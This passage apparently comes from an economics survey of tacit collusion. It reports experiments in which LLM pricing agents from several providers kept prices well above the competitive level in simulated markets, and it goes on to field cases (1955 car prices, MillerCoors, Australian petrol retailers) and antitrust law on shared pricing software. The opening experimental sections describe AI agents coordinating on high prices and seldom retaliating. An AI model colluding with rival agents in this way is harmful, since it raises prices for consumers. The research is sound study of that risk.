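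Results differ widely between models. Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. The instructions had the same effect, but prices were much lower. Under the warning about profitability, 76 per cent of runs ended above the one-round price and only 5 per cent above the monopoly price. Under the other instructions, the average price was below the one-round level. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, two copies of a small DeepSeek reasoning model began near the one-round price. Over 300 rounds, their average price was 1.67 and their average profit was 44 per cent of the way from the one-round level to the monopoly level.

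Competing firms may well buy different models. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this in a logit market with four firms, where the one-round price is 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. Lee used the cheapest current model from each of four providers, with reasoning turned off or set to its minimum. Every firm saw the last 20 rounds and its own short notes, and was told to maximise long-run profit. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times for 200 rounds. The table gives results for the last 50 rounds, with profit on a scale where 0 is the one-round equilibrium and 100 per cent is the monopoly outcome:

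| Sellers | Profit | Average price | Runs with settled prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 79% | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 72% | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −15% | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 2% | 1.41 | 5 |

The four GPT firms earned little because their prices, which never settled, drifted far above the monopoly level. In four of the Gemini runs, all firms also priced too high. They opened at 3.00 and stayed there, each earning less than half of the one-round profit.

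Mixing models did not lower profits in general. The results seem to depend largely on where prices start and when they stop moving. Gemini always opened at 3.00 and Claude at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which both models almost stopped adjusting them. Markets with two Gemini firms therefore tended to settle at higher prices. But the individual differences between mixed and unmixed markets are statistically weak, except for the low profits in the market with one Gemini firm and one Claude firm.

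The firms that kept the price up did not earn the most. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek firms, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek 1.79, but DeepSeek reached 87 per cent on the same profit scale and Gemini 59 per cent. Across all the pairings, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. In the market with one firm of each, Claude earned slightly more than DeepSeek.

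The firms maintained these prices with little retaliation. After round 30, a Gemini firm that a rival had just undercut lowered its own price in the next round only 22 per cent of the time, and a Claude firm 18 per cent. A firm that cut to 1.50 while the others charged the monopoly price would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 for at least one round, but the firms mostly did not take such gains. More capable models might find them and compete harder, or might better predict what they would lose in a price war. Lee's ranking applies only to these small models and this set of instructions.

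### People who can delegate their prices

In most of these experiments, every firm uses the software. Normann and colleagues let some participants choose whether to use it. Their 300 participants played five repeated duopoly games for money, with a 95 per cent chance of another round after each one. They chose whole-number prices, and the monopoly price was 4. A third of them always set their own prices. Another third could hand over pricing to a program for a whole game, and the rest could ask for its advice but were free to ignore it.

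The program was the trained Q-learning strategy described earlier, which charges 4 and punishes a price cut by charging 1. Unlike the programs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested, it could not be exploited. A rival that undercut it earned 180 and then 30, for a total of 210, compared with 240 from charging 4 in both rounds.

Between 45 and 86 per cent of participants used the program, depending on the game, and more did so when they could overrule it. The average selling prices were:

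| | First game | Last game |
|---|---|---|
| No program | 2.52 | 3.12 |
| Program could set prices | 3.16 | 2.72 |
| Program could give advice | 2.09 | 2.22 |

When both firms delegated pricing to the program, they always charged 4. But after the first game, both firms delegated in only about a quarter of the markets where people could do so. In the rest, at least one person set prices by hand, and some undercut the program even though it cost them money. Participants who took advice often followed the recommendation to punish a price cut but not the later one to return to 4. Participants without a program learned to cooperate with experience and ended with the highest prices.

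A study of German petrol stations suggests that whether both firms use software also matters in real markets. Lee reports that Assad and co-authors found in 2024 that margins in local duopolies rose after both stations had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. If faster reactions alone had raised margins, as in Brown and MacKay's model, one adopter should have been enough. The pattern fits programs that have learned to punish price cuts, but also programs that have stopped searching for profitable cuts.

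## Evidence from real markets

Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely observe what a firm pays to make one more unit, and company accounts do not show it. Bresnahan (1987), in *Competition and Collusion in the American Automobile Industry*, concluded that there was a price war in 1955, although the accounting profits of the five largest American carmakers rose by almost three quarters that year. Those profits are poor evidence of weak competition. Carmakers spend much of their money on factories and new designs, and accountants spread these costs over many years, so any year of high sales looks profitable.

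Even a reliable measure of the margin would not show what caused it, since differentiated products or limited capacity can raise prices without collusion. Known cartels are also an unusual sample, because they are the ones that authorities caught. Davies and Olczak (2008), in *Tacit versus Overt Collusion Firm Asymmetries and Numbers*, found that prosecuted cartels had six members on average, often of very unequal size. By contrast, experiments and the European Commission's merger decisions mostly link tacit collusion to two firms of similar size. Perhaps firms need to talk in order to collude only when there are more than a few of them. But larger cartels also have more people who might inform on them, so authorities may catch them more often.

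Researchers therefore learn most from markets in which pricing changed while much else stayed the same.

### The car price war of 1955

American carmakers built 7.9 million cars in the 1955 model year, compared with 5.5 million the year before and 5.8 million the year after. Car prices fell relative to other prices, although the economy was growing. The economist Paul Samuelson used to tell students he would fail any paper claiming to explain that year's car sales.

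Bresnahan tested whether the carmakers had suspended their collusion for a year. He did not know their costs, but he knew which company made which model. When competing companies make two nearly identical cars, both prices have to be close to cost, because buyers would switch for a small saving. When one company makes both, or the two companies collude, both prices can stay well above cost. A car's margin therefore depends heavily on whether a rival makes its closest substitute if the companies compete, but not if they collude.

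For each year from 1954 to 1956, Bresnahan collected the list prices, production figures and physical features of 80 to 85 car models. He ranked the models by estimated quality and calculated the prices and sales that collusion and one-round price competition would each produce. He could reject price competition but not collusion for 1954 and 1956, and collusion but not price competition for 1955.

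He also estimated that if collusion had continued, the companies would have sold about 7.1 million cars in 1955, at prices slightly above those of the surrounding years. Stronger demand therefore explains more than half of the rise in sales, and the price war explains the remaining 0.8 million cars. A price war should have the largest effect on small cars, which all the big companies made, and buyers did shift towards smaller and cheaper cars that year.

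The main version of the model makes the strong assumptions that each car competes only with the next better and the next worse one, and that buyers ignore the fact that cars last for years. Bresnahan relaxed each of these assumptions in turn, and price competition still fitted best in 1955 and collusion in the other two years.

The study suggests that the same few firms can move from one equilibrium to another and back within two years, as the folk theorem allows. But it does not explain what started the price war, and the carmakers may never have stopped colluding. In *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), Rotemberg and Saloner theorized that colluding firms charge less in booms and gave the 1950s car industry as an example. Bresnahan compared full collusion with none, so his test cannot rule out partial collusion at a lower price. Spending on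 other durable goods rose again in 1956, when car prices went back up, which is some evidence against the boom as an explanation.

### Beer prices after a merger

In June 2008, the US Department of Justice allowed Miller and Coors, the country's second- and third-largest brewers, to combine their American businesses as MillerCoors. It expected the cost savings to outweigh any harm to competition. In *Understanding the Price Effects of the MillerCoors Joint Venture*, Miller and Weinberg (2017) used supermarket sales in 39 regions from 2001 to 2011 to study what happened to prices.

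Inflation-adjusted beer prices had fallen slowly for seven years. In the autumn of 2008, the prices of Miller Lite and Coors Light rose by about 8 per cent and stayed up. So did the price of Bud Light, although its maker, Anheuser-Busch, had no part in the merger of Miller and Coors. The prices of the imported beers Corona and Heineken continued to fall.

Some price increase would be normal even without collusion, because Miller and Coors no longer had to compete with each other, and when they charged more, Anheuser-Busch could profitably do the same. Miller and Weinberg estimated how drinkers switch between brands when prices change, and used this to calculate the one-round equilibrium after the merger. Actual prices were 6 to 8 per cent higher than in that equilibrium, and margins were 17 to 18 per cent higher.

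An earlier draft, *The Market Power Effects of a Merger* (2016), expresses the result differently, finding that the two brewers priced as if each valued a dollar of the other's profit at 26 cents. The figure would be zero in one-round competition and a dollar if the two colluded fully. Without coordination, Anheuser-Busch's costs would have had to rise by 13 per cent to explain its prices, and Miller and Weinberg found no support for such a rise in the company's public documents.

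*Efficiencies Brewed* (Ashenfelter, Hosken and Weinberg, 2013) seems more favourable to the merger. It estimates that higher concentration raised beer prices by 2 per cent on average and that cost savings offset nearly all of this increase. But it compares regions where the merger changed concentration and costs by different amounts, and such a comparison cannot explain a price rise common to all regions, such as the rise of about 4 per cent that Miller and Weinberg found for the two domestic brewers.

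The study is relevant to how the number of firms affects collusion, since the merger reduced three large domestic brewers to two. Impatience is unlikely to have kept the three from colluding before the merger. Brewers usually change their prices only once a year, but even over a full year their discount factor is far above the critical value for three firms selling the same product. The merger more plausibly helped the remaining firms predict each other's behavior. The Department of Justice later quoted internal documents in which Anheuser-Busch aimed for "the highest level of followership in the short-term". According to the department, one of the two brewers announced a price increase each summer and withdrew it if the other did not follow.

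Miller and Weinberg acknowledge that they cannot rule out every other explanation for the higher prices. A recession began at about the same time, and weak demand makes high prices easier to sustain in Rotemberg and Saloner's model. But beer prices stayed high during the recovery. Supermarkets may have preferred to charge the same price for all three light beers. Each brewer may also have raised its price to convince its rival that it had high costs.

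### How petrol stations in Perth learned to coordinate

Perth's petrol market is unusually close to the textbook repeated game. A law requires stations to set their prices simultaneously and the government to publish them, so retailers can see every past price. *Learning to Coordinate* (Byrne and de Roos, 2019) uses 1.6 million of these prices, from 2001 to 2015, to show how the retailers reached higher margins.

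Prices already moved in cycles, but before 2009 the jumps came on different days of the week. Stations then kept cutting until prices were close to wholesale cost. BP, the largest retailer with 22 per cent of stations, changed this over about three years:

| Period | BP | Its main rivals |
|---|---|---|
| April to July 2009 | Raises prices on Wednesdays | Follow on Thursdays |
| August to November 2009 | Still raises prices on Wednesdays | Wait until Friday, after Caltex does so first |
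| December 2009 to February 2010 | Moves to Fridays | The regular cycle breaks down |
| March 2010 | Moves to Thursday for one week, then leads on Wednesdays again | Raise prices on Thursdays from the following week |
| From August 2012 | Raises prices on Thursdays | Raise prices on Thursdays |

Leading price increases was expensive for BP. For four months, it charged 10 to 15 per cent more than its rivals for two days of every week while they waited until Friday. Later it led with only a small group of stations, between 12 and 16 in January 2011. Rivals could also see from these stations how far to raise their own prices. Until August 2012, each large rival's typical Thursday price exactly matched the price BP's leading stations had set on Wednesday in at least 90 per cent of weeks.

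BP also seems to have tested whether its rivals still needed a leader. In six separate weeks, none of its stations raised prices on Wednesday. The first time, Coles and Woolworths, two supermarket chains that sell petrol, waited until Friday to raise theirs, instead of Thursday. In later tests they raised prices on Thursday without BP going first, and BP eventually stopped leading.

From March 2010, the retailers also cut their prices by exactly 2 cents a litre per day. Each week's cuts then totalled 12 cents, regardless of the wholesale price, so prices no longer had to fall close to cost before rising again. The average margin rose from 4.9 to 10 cents a litre. Margins also grew in other Australian cities, but Perth's grew by 1 to 3.5 cents more, depending on the period and method, or between about a fifth and two thirds of the earlier level.

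This is the most direct field evidence that firms can meet the other conditions for collusion and still lack coordination. There were no major changes in demand, the rules or the set of firms during the transition, and the retailers had been able to see each other's prices since 2001. They had been patient and informed enough to collude for years, but they had not settled on a day and a pattern of cuts. Byrne and de Roos cannot rule out that the retailers also telephoned each other, but the rivals adapted slowly and unevenly, which looks more like learning than carrying out an agreement.

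### A price war and a court case in Melbourne

Melbourne's petrol retailers could change their prices at any time of day, which gave them more to disagree about. They subscribed to Informed Sources, a private service that showed them each other's prices almost immediately. UNSW BusinessThink's *How petrol retailers coordinate prices to increase profits* describes research by Byrne and co-authors covering 2007 to 2013.

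At first, the retailers raised their prices every Wednesday. BP and Coles went first, and smaller retailers, particularly Woolworths, followed some hours later. The delay won the followers extra customers, which the leaders tolerated to keep them cooperating. When the delay grew too long, the dominant retailer stopped leading. In one case it charged less than the wholesale cost of petrol for four weeks in a row. The day of the price rise then shifted through the week during 18 months of instability. The retailers eventually settled on a new pattern, in which a few stations move first and the rest follow over several days. By then, average margins were about 30 per cent higher than at the start.

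Prices fell below cost in this market, which had few firms and almost perfect information. The retailers all wanted high prices but disagreed about how to share the gains. Byrne interprets the four weeks of below-cost prices as both a punishment and a signal that the leader would not accept a longer delay. Prices alone cannot confirm this motive, because a retailer trying to win customers permanently might have set the same prices.

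The Australian competition authority took the petrol price-sharing service Informed Sources and five petrol retailers to court in 2014. Under a settlement, Coles left the service in April 2016. The authority expected more competition because Coles could no longer follow its rivals' prices so closely, but Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2025) found in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* that competition weakened. According to a 2023 draft of the study, margins rose by 5.9 cents a litre at Coles and 3.4 cents at its rivals, or by roughly half. Coles lost a third of its market share and its daily profit rose by only 4 per cent, while its rivals' profits rose by 38 to 77 per cent.

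Byrne and colleagues explain this without collusion, using the same logic as Brown and MacKay's work on unequal repricing speed. A retailer that cannot see its rivals' prices cannot react to them quickly, so it is in effect committed to its own price. Suppose two stations at opposite ends of a road each have a margin of 10 cents when they set prices at the same time. If one has to set its price first, their model predicts that its margin will be 15 cents and the other station's 12.5 cents. The leader's profit rises by an eighth, and the follower's by more than half.

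The case shows that taking information away from one firm does not necessarily lower prices. Informed Sources sent people out to record Coles's prices for its remaining subscribers, so the case does not test what would happen if no firm could see the others' prices. The retailers may also have kept colluding in a new way. Byrne and colleagues argue in *Price Coordination with Asymmetric Information Sharing* (2024) that removing a single firm from such a service may fail to disrupt coordination.

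### How long cartels last

Cartels sometimes leave letters and minutes, so historians can check what their members knew and intended. Levenstein's *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?* uses such records to study a cartel of bromine producers from 1885 to 1914. Patience, information about rivals, the ability to punish and members' expectations all affected how well the cartel did, much as the theory of repeated games predicts.

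Levenstein and Valerie Suslow later reviewed many such studies in *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006). The average cartel lasted about five years, but many broke up within a year or two and some survived for decades. Cheating ended some cartels, but new competitors and changing conditions were greater difficulties, which forced members to renegotiate their agreement. Price wars often grew out of this bargaining, as in Melbourne.

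The review suggests that cartels usually fail because their agreements fit the market poorly, rather than because their members are impatient. Cartel lifetimes are hard to interpret, though, because some cartels end only when an authority discovers them and others are never discovered.

### Where the law draws the line

Economists' definition of collusion does not depend on how firms arrived at high prices, but Davies and Olczak describe the usual legal position as being that collusion is illegal only if firms explicitly coordinate. Prosecutors therefore look for evidence of communication, such as recorded calls and internal messages. In a petrol cartel in Quebec, retailers made up to 65 telephone calls in a day to arrange a price increase. The Melbourne retailers achieved something similar by watching each other's prices.

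A ban on tacit collusion would be hard to write, since a court can hardly order a petrol station to ignore the prices across the road. Authorities instead try to prevent it by blocking mergers that would make it likely. In the Airtours case of 2002, a European court set three conditions for blocking a merger on this ground (summarised in Engel, 2015, *Tacit Collusion: The Neglected Experimental Evidence*). The remaining firms must be able to monitor each other, their coordination must be sustainable over time, and competitors and customers must be unable to undermine it.

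An Italian case shows how hard it is to tell whether companies that behave similarly are colluding. Di Tillio's textbook chapter *Competition on Price* describes how the telephone companies TIM, Vodafone and Wind Tre switched from monthly bills to bills every 28 days in 2015 and 2016. This brought in about 8.6 per cent more revenue a year. When the companies had to return to monthly bills in 2018, they raised their monthly fees by the same 8.6 per cent. The Italian competition authority imposed fines totalling €228 million, but an administrative court in Rome annulled them in 2021.

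Di Tillio calls the companies' behaviour tacit collusion, but the authority needed to show more, because European law prohibits agreements and concerted practices, not parallel prices as such. The identical increases are weak evidence of contact. A year has about 13.04 periods of 28 days, and 13.04 divided by 12 is 1.086, so any company that wanted to keep its yearly revenue would have arrived at 8.6 per cent independently. The arithmetic does not explain why each company was confident the others would not undercut it.

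Shared pricing software makes illegal agreements harder to identify, because competitors can give their data to the same supplier without contacting each other. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), a law firm's review of the American position in November 2026, reports that a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Atlantic City hotels in July. The plaintiffs allege that the hotels gave current, non-public prices and occupancy figures to a common platform, knew that their competitors did the same, and nearly always followed its recommendations. The court held that these allegations, if true, could amount to an illegal agreement.

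In September, Daniel Glad of the Department of Justice advised companies to know what data go into their pricing tools and whether the tools pool competitors' private information. Glad also said that the hotel case is civil and at an early stage, whereas in a criminal case the government has to prove an agreement beyond reasonable doubt. The department is settling with landlords one by one in its case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents using data that landlords share.

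Sharing future prices with competitors is illegal in the European Union even without proof that it raised prices, while American courts weigh the benefits of an exchange against its harm. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines extend the European rule to information that competitors exchange through a third party, including a shared algorithm. Neither approach clearly covers programs that use only public prices and learn separately to keep prices high.
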